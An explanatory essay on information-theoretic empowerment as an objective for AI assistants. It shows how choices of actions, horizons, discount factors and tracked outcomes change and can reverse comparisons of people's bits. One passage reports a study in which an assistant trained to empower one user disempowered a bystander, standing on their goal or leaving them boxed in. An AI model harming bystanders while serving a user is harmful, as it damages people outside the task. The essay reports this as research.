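# Comparing people's empowerment in bits: how modeling choices set each person's weight in an AI's objective

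## What empowerment in bits measures and why the numbers look comparable

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. It comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication, and its unit is the bit. An agent whose actions make no difference has zero bits. An agent who can reliably bring about either of two outcomes has one bit, and each doubling of the number of outcomes adds another. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed the measure as a general-purpose motive for robots and simulated organisms. Other researchers later turned it into an objective for AI assistants. An assistant with this objective acts to keep a person's influence over the world as large as possible, instead of guessing what the person wants.

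Such an assistant can serve one person by tracking only whether that person's number goes up or down, but to serve several people it must weigh their numbers against each other. Whether that comparison makes sense depends on what the numbers measure.

### Channels, bits and capacity

In information theory, a channel links what a sender puts in to what a receiver gets out. Noise may garble the signal, so a channel is described by a table of the probability of each output given each input. Empowerment treats a person's action, A, as the input and a later state of the world, S′, as the output. The person's channel is the table of probabilities p(s′|a), each giving the chance of state s′ after action a.

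A light switch is about the smallest example. It has two actions, up and down, and two outcomes, lamp on and lamp off. If the switch works, anyone who sees the lamp knows which way the person flipped the switch. How much they learn depends on what they could have guessed beforehand. If the person flips it up half the time, an observer learns one bit, the information needed to decide between two equally likely answers. If the person flips it up three times in four, the observer could usually have guessed correctly, and so learns only 0.81 bits on average. If the person always flips it up, the observer learns nothing from the lamp.

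This average is the mutual information between action and outcome:

I(A; S′) = Σ p(a) p(s′|a) log₂ [ p(s′|a) / p(s′) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of action and outcome, p(a) is how often the person takes action a, and p(s′) is how often outcome s′ occurs overall. Mutual information therefore has two ingredients, the channel and the person's habits. Channel capacity removes the second. It is the highest mutual information that the channel allows over every possible way of choosing the actions:

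C = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

The working switch has a capacity of one bit, however its owner uses it. If faulty wiring leaves the lamp in the wrong state one time in ten, the capacity falls to 0.53 bits, which the owner still achieves by choosing both positions equally often. Raising 2 to that power gives about 1.4, so the faulty switch is equivalent to roughly 1.4 reliable outcomes, compared with 2 for the working one.

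Empowerment is this capacity. In the original definition by Klyubin and colleagues, A is a sequence of n actions and S′ is the agent's sensor reading after the last one, so the measure covers only influence that the agent can perceive. Later definitions often use the state of the world instead of the sensor reading. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses the whole sequence of states along the way and lets each action depend on what has happened so far.

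In a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one result, the formula collapses into a count. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, give the derivation. Mutual information equals H(S′) − H(S′|A), where H is entropy, the uncertainty about a quantity in bits. The second term is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the action is known, and in a deterministic world nothing remains. So the capacity is the largest H(S′) that the agent can produce. Entropy peaks when all reachable outcomes are equally likely, and the agent can make them equally likely by picking one action for each outcome and choosing evenly among those. With N reachable outcomes the result is

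C = log₂ N

Empowerment depends on which outcomes an agent can bring about, not on how many actions it has. Klyubin and colleagues put an agent on an infinite square grid with five actions (a step in each of four directions, or staying put). After one step it can be in any of 5 cells, which gives log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Two steps allow 25 action sequences, but many end in the same cell, so the agent can reach only 13 cells, which gives 3.70 bits. An agent with a hundred actions that all produce the same result has zero empowerment.

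When outcomes are noisy, counting no longer works, and the usual way to find the best p(a) is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It typically starts with equal probability on every action. For each action, it computes how far that action's outcome probabilities lie from the average over all actions. It then shifts probability toward the actions that differ most from the average and repeats until the estimate of the capacity stops changing. This is quick for a small table but infeasible for large state spaces and long action sequences, so much of the later literature is about ways to avoid the calculation.

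### What a person could do and what a person does

The action distribution p(a) that achieves the capacity is used to calculate empowerment. Nobody has to choose actions according to it, and an agent that seeks high empowerment usually does not. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, give the example of an agent that may prefer to stand at the edge of a cliff because jumping is one more option, even if it never jumps.

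The mutual information under one particular way of choosing actions is called effective empowerment in most recent papers and realized empowerment here. It can never exceed the capacity, which is its maximum over all ways of choosing actions. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a hiker on a mountain. A hiker who stays at the peak, from which many trails lead down, keeps a high capacity, but realized empowerment comes from going down different trails on different occasions.

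The distinction between capacity and realized empowerment matters more for comparing people than for a single agent. Someone who could leave the house by any of 32 routes but takes the same one every morning has a capacity of five bits and a realized empowerment of zero. Purposeful behavior generally lowers realized empowerment in this way. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that when a person pursues a goal without any randomness, the course of events carries information about which goal it was but nothing further about the person's actions. A low realized value may therefore mean that a person is trapped or has simply made up their mind. Capacity distinguishes these cases, which makes it the better candidate for comparing how much influence people have, although it also counts influence that no one would ever care to use.

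Papers do not always use different terms for capacity and realized empowerment, so "empowerment" may mean different quantities in different papers. Below, it means capacity unless preceded by "realized".

### From a robot's own motive to an objective for assistants

The first decade of research on empowerment mostly studied agents that maximize their own empowerment. A simulated agent with this motive moves to the well-connected parts of a maze, or balances a pole, with no reward for doing either. Applying the idea to other people's empowerment takes a small change to the mathematics. The robot still chooses its own actions, but its objective is now the capacity of a human's channel instead of its own.

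Salge and Polani proposed this in 2017 as a replacement for Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids harming humans. In one of their simulations, a laser beam stops a person from passing but cannot hurt the robot, and the robot scores highest in positions where its body blocks the beam and lets the person through. They also described a computer-game companion whose score is a linear combination of several kinds of empowerment, its own and those that involve the player. The companion first saves itself, then rescues the player, who has more health and can wait. Early work was therefore already adding different agents' empowerment in bits, though in a toy setting where the proportions mattered little.

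In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) turned the idea into a training method. Their assistant's reward is the task's usual reward plus a coefficient times the human's empowerment. In a grid world, a simulated person sat in the center with heavy blocks on all four sides, and the assistant could move the blocks. An assistant that tried to infer the person's goal, with every cell as a candidate, got the person there in 50% of trials, taking 2.3 steps on average when it succeeded. The empowerment-based assistant succeeded in 100% of trials but took 4.8 steps on average. With only two candidate goals, one of them the true goal, goal inference also reached 100% and was faster, so empowerment's advantage was in cases where the assistant did not know what to look for. Du and colleagues then tested the approach on real people steering a simulated lunar lander. Computing the capacity there would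 have taken too much computation, so they used the variance of the final states instead, and the users landed successfully more often.

That stand-in did not scale well. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) switched from capacity to realized empowerment, partly because an assistant can observe only what people do, not what they might have done. Its method trains a neural network to predict which future states tend to follow which human actions, then rewards the assistant when the human's action makes a large difference to that prediction. In one kitchen layout of the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, the method scored 91, compared with 5 for the method of Du and colleagues and 69 for an assistant acting at random. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the same objective to language models that help people write code.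 The assistant learns to complete text up to the next point where the human has a real decision to make.

The forum post *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* argues that safe AI does not need a detailed model of human values: "It simply needs to empower us." The difficulty is deciding who "us" includes. All the experiments above involved a single human, and Myers and colleagues say that whom to empower is a key consideration their paper leaves open.

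### Why several people force a comparison

How we compare people's empowerment matters in practice because, in a shared space, raising one person's empowerment can lower another's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) built small grid worlds with a user, an assistant and a bystander, and trained the assistant to raise the user's realized empowerment. Depending on what the assistant could do, the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under a randomly acting assistant in 27% to 56% of the randomly generated layouts. The assistant was not trained to harm the bystander. It might stand on the bystander's goal square, or leave a box that trapped the bystander in a corner because moving it would not help the user.

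Yang and colleagues tried to protect the bystander by having the assistant maximize the sum of the two people's values, weighted equally. In the layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander, this joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in about half and made no significant difference in the rest. It also reduced the user's reward considerably. They say there is "no ground truth as to who to prioritize" when choosing the weights.

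An equal-weight sum is an aggregation rule, a formula that turns several people's values into one number for the AI to raise. Under this rule, a one-bit loss to the bystander is acceptable whenever the user gains more than one bit. The rule therefore depends on a claim that one person's gain is larger than another's gain or loss, which we can call a unit comparison. Rules that favor the person with the least empowerment require a level comparison, a claim that one person has more empowerment than another. Leaving the bystander out is also a choice of weights, since it gives the bystander a weight of zero.

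Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, say that the empowerment literature had not dealt with aggregation across several humans. Their proposal combines the power of a whole population in one formula. It replaces channel capacity with a measure based on goals, but still measures power in bits. A person who can attain any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power. Measuring goals instead of influence does not by itself remove the need to compare people's bits.

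### The case that bits are comparable

Empowerment seems, for good reasons, to avoid a problem that arises when adding up different people's utilities. Standard decision theory fixes a person's utility function only up to the choice of a zero and a unit. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten leaves the preferences they represent unchanged, but makes that person dominate any sum. People have therefore long doubted that such sums mean anything.

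A channel has zero capacity exactly when every action leads to the same probabilities over outcomes, so that what the person does makes no difference. Zero therefore means the absence of any influence, and it means this for everybody, unlike the zero of the Celsius scale, which is a convention. Salge and colleagues even treat zero empowerment as equivalent to the agent's death.

The unit is also fixed, with each additional bit representing a doubling of reliable options. A person who goes from 8 reachable outcomes to 16 gains one bit, and so does a person who goes from 32 to 64. Taking logarithms to a different base would rescale everyone's number by the same factor and change no comparison. If a person controls two things that do not affect each other, the capacity of both together is the sum of the two capacities.

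The formula for mutual information contains only probabilities, so renaming or reordering the outcomes or actions doesn't change the result, as long as the old and new ones correspond one to one. The modeler's choice of labels therefore can't change the number, even if the labels reflect a view of which outcomes are good or important.

Empowerment in bits measures how much a person could communicate through their actions to someone who sees only the recorded outcome. Anyone with three bits could send any one of eight messages. If the channel from actions to outcomes is noisy, this holds on average over many repetitions.

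If all this is right, empowerment behaves like length or mass, so it makes sense to say that one person has more of it than another or that two gains are equal. Researchers have described it in similar terms from early on. Salge and colleagues describe money in a bank account, social status among chimpanzees and the sugar around a bacterium as cases that the formalism treats uniformly, and they suggest using the measure to compare the average empowerment of different organisms. It would be an understandable mistake for an engineer who reads this to add up the bits of the people in a building.

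### Who chooses the channel

However, every step of this argument assumes that the channel is already specified. Anyone who correctly computes the capacity of a given table of probabilities will get the same number, but the theory doesn't determine which table represents a given person. To write one down, somebody has to list the person's actions, decide how far ahead to look, pick which features of the world to record, and settle how fine a difference counts as a different outcome. Invariance under renaming does not cover these choices. For example, splitting one outcome into two can change the capacity, because the old outcome no longer corresponds to exactly one new one.

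In the original setting this hardly mattered, because a robot's motors and sensors more or less dictate both lists. Even so, Klyubin and colleagues found that the values on their grid changed once the agent's sensor also registered the position of a box the agent could push. Salge and colleagues likewise acknowledge that applying the measure involves several choices that can affect the result. But when one agent compares its own possible situations under one fixed model, the same choices apply to every number, and no other agent's claims depend on them.

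Salge and Polani note that before a robot can compute a human's empowerment, it must identify the human's possible actions and how the human perceives the world. People have no hardware specification that supplies this information, and Salge and Polani expect the available models to be strongly abstracted. They also call the time horizon the central free parameter of the calculation. Comparing two people takes a model of each, and the mathematics does not require the two models to be abstracted to the same degree or in the same places.

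Suppose Ana and Ben share a house with an AI system that runs the doors, heating and appliances. A modeler describes each of them to the system. For simplicity, assume that each action's result is certain. In Ana's description, the modeler includes three features of the house that she can set independently, each with two possible states, so she can reach 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 outcomes. In Ben's, the modeler includes five such features, so he can reach 32.

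| | Recorded two-way features | Reachable outcomes | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 8 | 3 bits |
| Ben | 5 | 32 | 5 bits |

The figures of 3 and 5 bits follow directly from these two channels. If they are comparable in the way just described, Ben has two bits more than Ana, and one more independent two-way choice would add one bit for either of them. The calculation does not show whether the modeler was right to list three features for Ana and five for Ben. Ben may have more say over what happens in the house, his half of it may have more sensors, or the modeler may have known him better and thought of more things that he does. Any of these could lead to the same table of probabilities, and the capacity depends only on that table.

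## Choosing each person's actions and time horizon

A person's table of probabilities has one row for each action, so the modeler must first list what Ana and Ben can each do. The modeler then decides how far ahead to follow the effects of those actions. Both decisions can change a person's number of bits by a large factor, and sometimes change who has more.

### What counts as an action

An action may be a footstep, a turn of a thermostat, a spoken sentence or an instruction to a machine that then works for an hour on its own, and the formula treats them all alike. Salge and colleagues note that a modeler can always combine several independent means of acting into a single variable, so Ana's walking, talking and typing become one list of combinations. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, the human's actions are pieces of written text. In Heitzig and Potham's model, each person's list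 of actions may depend on the state of the world, so Ben can have fewer actions while he is asleep or when his phone battery is dead.

The list of actions affects what an empowerment-seeking system does. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) put simulated agents with different bodies into a Minecraft-like block world. Each agent rebuilt its surroundings to raise its own empowerment, and agents with different abilities produced visibly different worlds. The list also affects what an assistant does on someone else's behalf. If Ana's list includes climbing the stairs but she cannot climb them, an assistant that raises her modeled empowerment has no reason to install a stairlift.

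The modeler also decides how much behavior counts as one action. Take a person on the infinite grid described earlier, who can step to a neighboring cell or stay put. If one action is one pace, the person can reach any of 5 cells, which gives 2.32 bits. If one action is a walk of ten paces planned in advance, the same person can reach any of 221 cells, which gives 7.79 bits. A modeler who describes Ana's actions in paces and Ben's in errands, such as fetching the mail, would give Ben many more bits even if both could do the same things.

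### Duplicates and finer actions

A long list of actions is not a problem in itself, because adding exact duplicates leaves a person's capacity unchanged. Suppose that Ben can turn on the heating with the wall panel, with his phone or by asking the AI system, and that the recorded outcome is the same each time. Listing all three actions instead of one cannot raise his capacity, because an observer who sees only the outcome cannot tell which one he used. It cannot lower his capacity either, because capacity is a maximum over all ways of choosing actions. The probability that the best way of choosing gave to the single entry can be split among the three duplicates in any proportion, and every outcome then occurs as often as before.

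Some algorithms remove choices that duplicate the effects of others. Salge and colleagues describe impoverished empowerment, which builds long action sequences out of shorter ones. When several sequences end in the same state, it keeps only one. Ji and colleagues merge "skills", which are whole ways of behaving rather than single actions, when they lead to the same probabilities of future states.

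An action can also differ from all the others without increasing capacity. Suppose one button turns a lamp on, another turns it off, and a third does one or the other at random. The capacity is one bit with or without the third button. Ji and colleagues prove more generally that the best mix of skills puts no weight on a skill whose outcome probabilities are an average of what other behaviors would produce.

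Adding finer actions raises capacity only if an observer could, at least sometimes, tell their outcomes apart from those of the other actions. Suppose Ana's heating control has two settings, which give her one bit, and the modeler replaces it with a dial of 16 positions. If the model records only whether the room is above or below 20 degrees, she still has one bit, because two outcomes can carry at most one bit however many positions the dial has. If it records the temperature finely enough to separate all 16 positions, she has four bits.

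The protection against duplicates comes from the maximization. Finding the best way of choosing actions takes work, so it is tempting to skip that step and give every action on the list the same probability. Duplicates do affect the result of this shortcut. With two actions that lead to two different outcomes, it gives 1 bit. Add two duplicates of the first action, and the first outcome now occurs three times in four, so the value becomes

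−¾ log₂ ¾ − ¼ log₂ ¼ = 0.811 bits

The number has fallen by almost a fifth, even though the person can do exactly what they could do before. More duplicates of the first action lower it further, and duplicates of the second raise it again.

| Actions leading to the first outcome | Actions leading to the second outcome | Value with equal probabilities | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
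| 3 | 1 | 0.811 bits | 1 bit |
| 15 | 1 | 0.337 bits | 1 bit |
| 3 | 3 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

With this shortcut, a modeler who knows Ben well could lower Ben's number just by listing more ways he does the same thing.

The effect also occurs with action lists that aren't contrived. Of the 25 two-step sequences on the grid, five end where they started, but only one leads to the cell two steps north. Giving all 25 equal probability yields 3.54 bits, compared with a capacity of 3.70. Salge and colleagues (2014) remark that equal probabilities will almost never achieve the capacity in such cases.

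Ji and colleagues give an example without duplicates. One action always leads to outcome B, and the other leads to A or B with equal probability. Choosing both actions equally often gives 0.311 bits, while choosing the second action two times in five gives the capacity, 0.322 bits. The loss is small here, but two well-known skill-learning methods, VIC and DIAYN, in practice give equal probability to each skill in a finite set. Ji and colleagues show that drawing the skill from a continuous range solves the problem, because the learned behavior can then assign as much of the range as necessary to each way of acting.

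Realized empowerment also avoids the problem if it uses people's actual habits. Yang and colleagues calculate each person's mutual information under the policy that person follows in the simulation. If Ben turns on the heating once a day, listing three ways to do it divides that one occasion among three entries, and the mutual information stays the same.

### Looking several steps ahead

A single action may reveal little about a person's situation. Over one step, as Salge and colleagues point out, an agent locked in a room with walls just one step away has the same empowerment as an agent in an open field. The usual remedy is n-step empowerment:

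Cₙ = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ)

Here Sₙ is the state after the last action, and n is the horizon. The calculation treats each sequence as a single action, so in a deterministic world the result is still log₂ of the number of states the person can be in after n steps.

The horizon's effect depends on where a person is. On the open grid, a person can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps. In a corridor, where the only actions are forward, back and staying put, they can reach 2n + 1.

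| Horizon | Open grid | Corridor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 0.74 bits |
| 3 steps | 25 cells, 4.64 bits | 7 cells, 2.81 bits | 1.84 bits |
| 10 steps | 221 cells, 7.79 bits | 21 cells, 4.39 bits | 3.40 bits |

The person on the grid has more empowerment at every horizon, but the size of the lead depends on the number of steps, n. At longer horizons, the lead grows by about one bit each time n doubles, without limit. Anyone who reports the size of the lead therefore needs to give n as well.

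In a finite space, a long enough horizon has the opposite effect. Salge and colleagues reproduce a map of a 10 × 10 maze in which five-step empowerment varies by cell from 3.46 to 5.52 bits. Over 100 steps, the agent could get from any cell to any other, so every cell would have log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an all-powerful agent has no reason to prefer one place to another. If Ana is at the end of a long passage and Ben is in the central hall, they have the same empowerment from movement once the horizon is long enough for either of them to reach any part of the house.

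The horizon can also reverse a ranking. Suppose Ana is renovating the house. At each step she makes one lasting two-way decision, so her reachable outcomes double every time and she has n bits at a horizon of n steps. Ben chooses one of 32 settings for the heating and lights. Each choice takes effect immediately and replaces the last, so he has 5 bits at every horizon.

| Horizon | Ana | Ben | Who has more |
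|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 bit | 5 bits | Ben |
| 3 steps | 3 bits | 5 bits | Ben |
| 5 steps | 5 bits | 5 bits | Neither |
| 10 steps | 10 bits | 5 bits | Ana |

At n = 3, this model gives the 3 and 5 bits of the original example. A rule that favors the person with the least empowerment would help Ana at three steps and Ben at ten, although neither of them has changed.

The standard definition also assumes that people choose their whole sequence of actions in advance and can't adjust it to what they observe along the way. For example, a vending machine might assign tea and coffee to its two buttons at random, show the labels after the first step and take an order at the second. A person has one bit of influence over which drink comes out if they can read the labels before choosing, but zero bits if they have to commit in advance. Salge and colleagues mention earlier work in which such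 feedback raised empowerment, though they expect little difference in most scenarios. The exceptions matter when comparing people, because ignoring feedback reduces measured empowerment more for someone who gets by through checking and correcting than for someone with reliable routines. Ji and colleagues avoid the assumption by using skills that can react to the current state.

In practice, computing power often determines the horizon. With five actions, there are 5ⁿ possible sequences of n steps, which is 3,125 for five steps and almost ten million for ten. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, simulated an agent on a 5 × 5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners, eight steps apart. With a horizon of five steps, the empowerment-seeking agent stayed around one food source. A ten-step horizon would have included the other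 source too, but the researchers ruled it out because it required too much computation.

Random sampling makes longer horizons feasible to compute, but its errors are larger for some people than for others. In *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search*, Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) discuss an agent with 12 actions and a horizon of 15 steps. The agent could sometimes reach a region with many options, but only by starting with a very specific sequence of actions. Few random samples started with that sequence, so the estimate missed most of the options in that region. For a person who starts every outing with a fixed routine, such as getting into a wheelchair and lowering a ramp, the estimate would likewise miss most of the options that follow the routine.

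A formula in the 2014 paper by Salge and colleagues can be used to estimate the size of the error. Suppose a person can reach ten states, but 91% of all sequences lead to one of them and 1% to each of the others. A hundred random sequences will find about 6.7 of the ten states on average, giving an estimate of 2.75 bits when the true value is 3.32. If the sequences were spread evenly, a hundred would almost certainly find all ten. Extra sequences that lead to the same state do not change the capacity, but they can make it harder to estimate. The tree search in the 2018 paper reduces the problem by sampling more from opening actions that have already led to new states.

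### Steps and clock time

The horizon n is measured in steps, which have no fixed duration. In a grid simulation, everyone can act once per step, so when Yang and colleagues use the same horizon for the user and the bystander, it covers the same amount of time for both, but people in a house do not all act at the same rate.

Suppose one person makes ten two-way choices in an hour, and all the results remain distinguishable at the end. That gives 2¹⁰ outcomes, or 10 bits. Another person makes only one such choice in the hour and has 1 bit. If the modeler instead uses a horizon of ten steps for both, they both have 10 bits, but the second person needs ten hours to get there. Extra choices add bits only if their results remain distinguishable. Ten choices about whether to flip the same light switch leave the lamp either on or off, which is one bit, unless the model also records the history of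 the choices. In that case every sequence is a separate outcome, and the modeler can raise a person's number nearly as much as they like by dividing time into smaller steps.

Whether to compare people over equal time or equal numbers of steps depends on why they take steps at different rates. Ben may use an app that logs every tap, while Ana tells the AI system what she wants in one sentence that settles ten things at once. Their rates then differ because of how their actions are logged. If Ana's sentence can bring about any of 1,024 outcomes, that single action gives her 10 bits, and modeling it as one two-way choice would be a mistake. But if Ana operates a communication device through a single switch and needs several minutes for each selection, she really can influence less in an hour than Ben can. A comparison over equal time shows this disadvantage, which a comparison over equal numbers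 of steps would hide.

An assistant may not reduce a slower person's disadvantage even if its measure of empowerment registers it. Suppose an interface upgrade turns every two-way choice into a four-way choice. Over an hour, a person who makes ten choices goes from 10 bits to 20, and a person who makes one goes from 1 bit to 2. An assistant that maximizes the sum of their bits would upgrade the faster person's interface first, because that adds 10 bits instead of 1. A rule that favors the person with the least empowerment would start with the slower person.

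A badly chosen horizon can also make useful help look worthless. Suppose Ana selects one of 8 outcomes by pressing her switch three times, choosing between two options with each press. The assistant gives her a panel with eight buttons instead, so she needs only one press. Her empowerment over one press rises from 1 bit to 3. But her empowerment over three presses was already 3 bits, and it stays at 3 if those 8 outcomes are the only ones, so a three-press horizon would show no benefit from the panel.

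The coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* provides this kind of help by filling in text up to the person's next real decision. A horizon of keystrokes or minutes captures that benefit, but one long enough for the person to finish the program even without the assistant could miss it.

### Discounting as a multiplier

With a fixed horizon, only the state after step n counts. Salge and colleagues (2018) also try a variant that counts the states reached along the way. Ji and colleagues replace the fixed horizon with a random stopping time. Before each step, the process continues with probability γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, and otherwise stops. The outcome is the state when the process stops. The average number of steps is γ/(1 − γ), which is 1 for γ = 0.5 and 19 for γ = 0.95.

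They work out a simple case in which each of K skills leads to a different state in one step and then stays there. With probability γ, the process gets past the starting state, and the final state shows which skill the agent used. That is worth log₂ K bits. With probability 1 − γ, the process stops at the start and the outcome reveals nothing. The capacity is therefore

C = γ log₂ K

In this case, a personal discount factor γ multiplies a person's bits. Ben's 32 outcomes give him 5 bits before discounting, and Ana's 8 give her 3. If Ben's γ is 0.5 and Ana's is 0.95, he has 2.5 bits and she has 2.85, more than Ben. The factor also multiplies gains, so doubling Ben's outcomes adds 0.5 bits, while doubling Ana's adds 0.95.

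Even a shared discount factor can favor one person over another, because some actions, such as planting trees, take longer to have an effect. If all K options look the same until step d, the outcome can reveal which one the person chose only if the process survives d steps, so the multiplier becomes γᵈ. For a delay of ten steps, it is 0.60 at γ = 0.95 and less than 0.001 at γ = 0.5, so at the lower value such actions give a person almost no empowerment.

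Heitzig and Potham also allow each person a separate discount factor, but they apply it to how well the person can attain each goal, before adding up the goals and taking the logarithm. The logarithm turns the factor into a subtraction. With the setting they consider most natural, multiplying a person's ability to attain each goal by 0.9 lowers that person's score by 0.30 bits, whether it was 3 bits or 5. A two-bit gap between Ana and Ben therefore stays at two bits, whereas multiplying their scores by 0.9 would shrink it to 1.8.

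This is by design, since one of their axioms requires that discounting everyone's capabilities by the same factor never change which of two situations is better for the group. The axiom does not cover factors that differ between people. A person with a factor of 0.5 loses two bits for each step of delay, compared with 0.30 bits for a factor of 0.9.

The discount factor also changes which places count as powerful. Ji and colleagues calculated empowerment for every cell of an 8 × 8 grid divided by a wall with one opening, using a sample of the possible skills. When the opening was in the middle, empowerment was high there for both γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.95. When it was in a corner, the most empowered places at γ = 0.5 were the centers of the two halves, which have many cells close by. At γ = 0.95, empowerment was highest around the opening, from which the agent can commit to either half. If Ana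 is in the middle of a room and Ben is in a doorway in the corner, Ana has more empowerment than Ben over the shorter timescale (γ = 0.5) and less over the longer one (γ = 0.95).

A paper may use a second discount factor to weight empowerment values calculated at different times. Yang and colleagues calculate empowerment over a fixed number of steps from each state the assistant visits, then add up these values, discounting later ones by γ. Changing γ therefore changes how much later values count in the total, but not how many steps each value covers.

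### Short, long and personal horizons

A short horizon takes less computation, and the model's predictions are more likely to be right. It also measures control that people need immediately, such as being able to leave the room or call for help, and it rewards an assistant for making things quicker. But it gives the assistant no reason to protect anything that lies beyond the horizon. With a horizon of an hour, letting Ana's passport expire would not lower her empowerment if she could not reach a border within that hour.

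A long horizon can capture such losses, along with projects like Ana's renovation that take time to build up. But it requires a much more accurate model. After 20 steps Ana would have 20 bits, or about a million outcomes, and that number is right only if all twenty decisions last and remain distinguishable. If the model wrongly lets her choices accumulate while Ben's replace one another, the error grows with every step. And where everyone can eventually reach every state, a long horizon hides differences that matter to people now.

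Using different horizons for different people can be reasonable. If a guest is staying for a week, their influence on the house next year matters far less than a resident's. A person who needs ten minutes for each action may also need a longer horizon for the model to include any of their projects. However, as the renovation and discount-factor examples show, a personal horizon can raise or lower someone's bits without any change in what they can do. A modeler who uses one should be able to justify it with a fact about the person, such as the length of a stay or a measured delay, and should choose it before seeing how it affects the ranking.

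For two residents like Ana and Ben, the natural starting point is to use the same period of clock time for both and model each with the number of actions they can actually take in it. There may be no single right period. Ben can have more empowerment over an hour while Ana has more over a month, so an assistant that has to choose between Ana and Ben needs a reason to care more about the hour or the month.

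## Choosing which outcomes count as different

Each column of a person's table of probabilities stands for an outcome, so the modeler has to decide what makes two outcomes different. This means choosing the tracked variables and the resolution. The tracked variables are the features of the world that the model records, such as whether the front door is locked or how warm the bedroom is. The resolution is the smallest difference in a tracked variable that counts as a different outcome. An outcome is then one combination of recorded values.

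### Tracked variables

Bits add up across tracked variables only if the person can set them in every combination, as in the base model of Ana and Ben. If Ana has three two-way features but only has time to change one today, she can reach 4 outcomes (change one of the three, or leave everything alone), which is 2 bits instead of 3. If the heating setting determines the room temperature, tracking the temperature as well adds no bits.

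A variable that the model does not track contributes zero bits, however much the person can do with it. Klyubin and colleagues demonstrated this with a box on a grid, in an experiment that Salge and colleagues describe in four versions. When the agent could push the box but not perceive it, every cell had the same five-step empowerment, as if there were no box. When the agent could also perceive the box, empowerment was higher near it, although the agent could do nothing new. When the agent could not move the box, the box got in the way and lowered empowerment nearby, whether or not the agent could perceive it.

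Tracking an extra variable never lowers a person's capacity, because an observer can always ignore it. Tracking it can raise the capacity even if the person has no control over that variable. Suppose a hallway light has a switch at each end, and flipping either one turns the lamp on or off. Ana controls one switch, and the other is equally likely to be up or down. If the outcome includes only the lamp's state, an observer learns nothing about what Ana did, so she has zero bits. If it also includes the other switch's position, the observer can work out her choice, so she has one bit.

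The list of variables can easily favor one way of living. Suppose the modeler adds a variable for who comes to dinner. Ana can invite any one of 15 neighbors or nobody, which gives her 16 options, or 4 bits on top of the 3 she already has. Ben has just moved to the area and knows none of the neighbors, so he gains nothing. Another modeler might leave out dinner and add a workshop machine with 8 settings that only Ben can use, which would give him 3 more bits and Ana none.

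| Tracked variables | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Original features of the house | 3 bits | 5 bits |
| Original features and dinner guests | 7 bits | 5 bits |
| Original features and workshop machine | 3 bits | 8 bits |
| All of these | 7 bits | 8 bits |

None of these lists is factually wrong, but each favors different people. A list that consists mostly of positions favors people who move around a lot, one that includes social ties favors people with many contacts, and one that includes money favors people who have more of it. Someone who can spend any whole number of euros up to 1,000 can reach 1,001 different balances, or about 10 bits, while a limit of 100,000 euros gives about 16.6 bits. Messages can outweigh everything else. Ten words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 1,000 give almost 100 bits, because capacity includes every possible message, even those that make no sense. If the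 model included the text of messages, Ana's 3 bits and Ben's 5 would hardly matter, and the comparison would mostly measure who can write more.

A short list of outcomes is less of a problem when there is only one person and the task is narrow. The coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* tracks only text, so it leaves out what the programmer could do away from the keyboard, but it doesn't have to weigh the programmer's empowerment against anyone else's.

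The tracked variables also determine what counts as a loss of control. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) simulated a flock of 125 agents and tracked only each agent's heading. Under ordinary flocking rules, average empowerment fell as the agents lined up. When each agent maximized its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. Shah and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Charlesworth and Turner, who used a similar objective but tracked what each agent could see. Those agents flocked together. The studies also differ in other ways, so the tracked variable may not fully explain the different results.

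Tracking everything would not solve the problem, because the protection against duplicate actions described earlier depends on leaving some details out. Suppose Ben can turn the heating on in three ways and off in one. He has 1 bit if the model tracks only whether the heating is on, but 2 bits if it also tracks which device he used.

To be fair, a modeler might choose the variables that best show each person's influence. Ana and Ben would then have different lists, and their numbers would partly reflect how hard the modeler had searched for each of them. Salge and colleagues describe a similar experiment in which Klyubin and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to find the sensor arrangement that gave a simulated agent the most empowerment, with a small penalty for each sensor. The best arrangement depended on where the agent started. Near the center of its world, the sensors located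 the center in two dimensions, but far away they registered little more than its direction.

### One bit per dimension for each halving

Many tracked variables, such as temperature, are continuous, so the model has to divide them into bins. If a person can set a quantity anywhere in a range R and the bins have width w, there are R/w bins and the person has log₂(R/w) bits. Halving the bin width doubles the number of bins and adds one bit. For d quantities that the person controls independently,

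C(w) = log₂(R₁ × … × R_d) − d log₂ w

so halving the width of all the bins adds d bits. The formula is approximate when a range does not divide evenly into bins, but the error shrinks as the bins get smaller. The growth stops once the bins are finer than the person's control. Recording the exact angle at which Ana's keys land on the table adds nothing if she can't control it.

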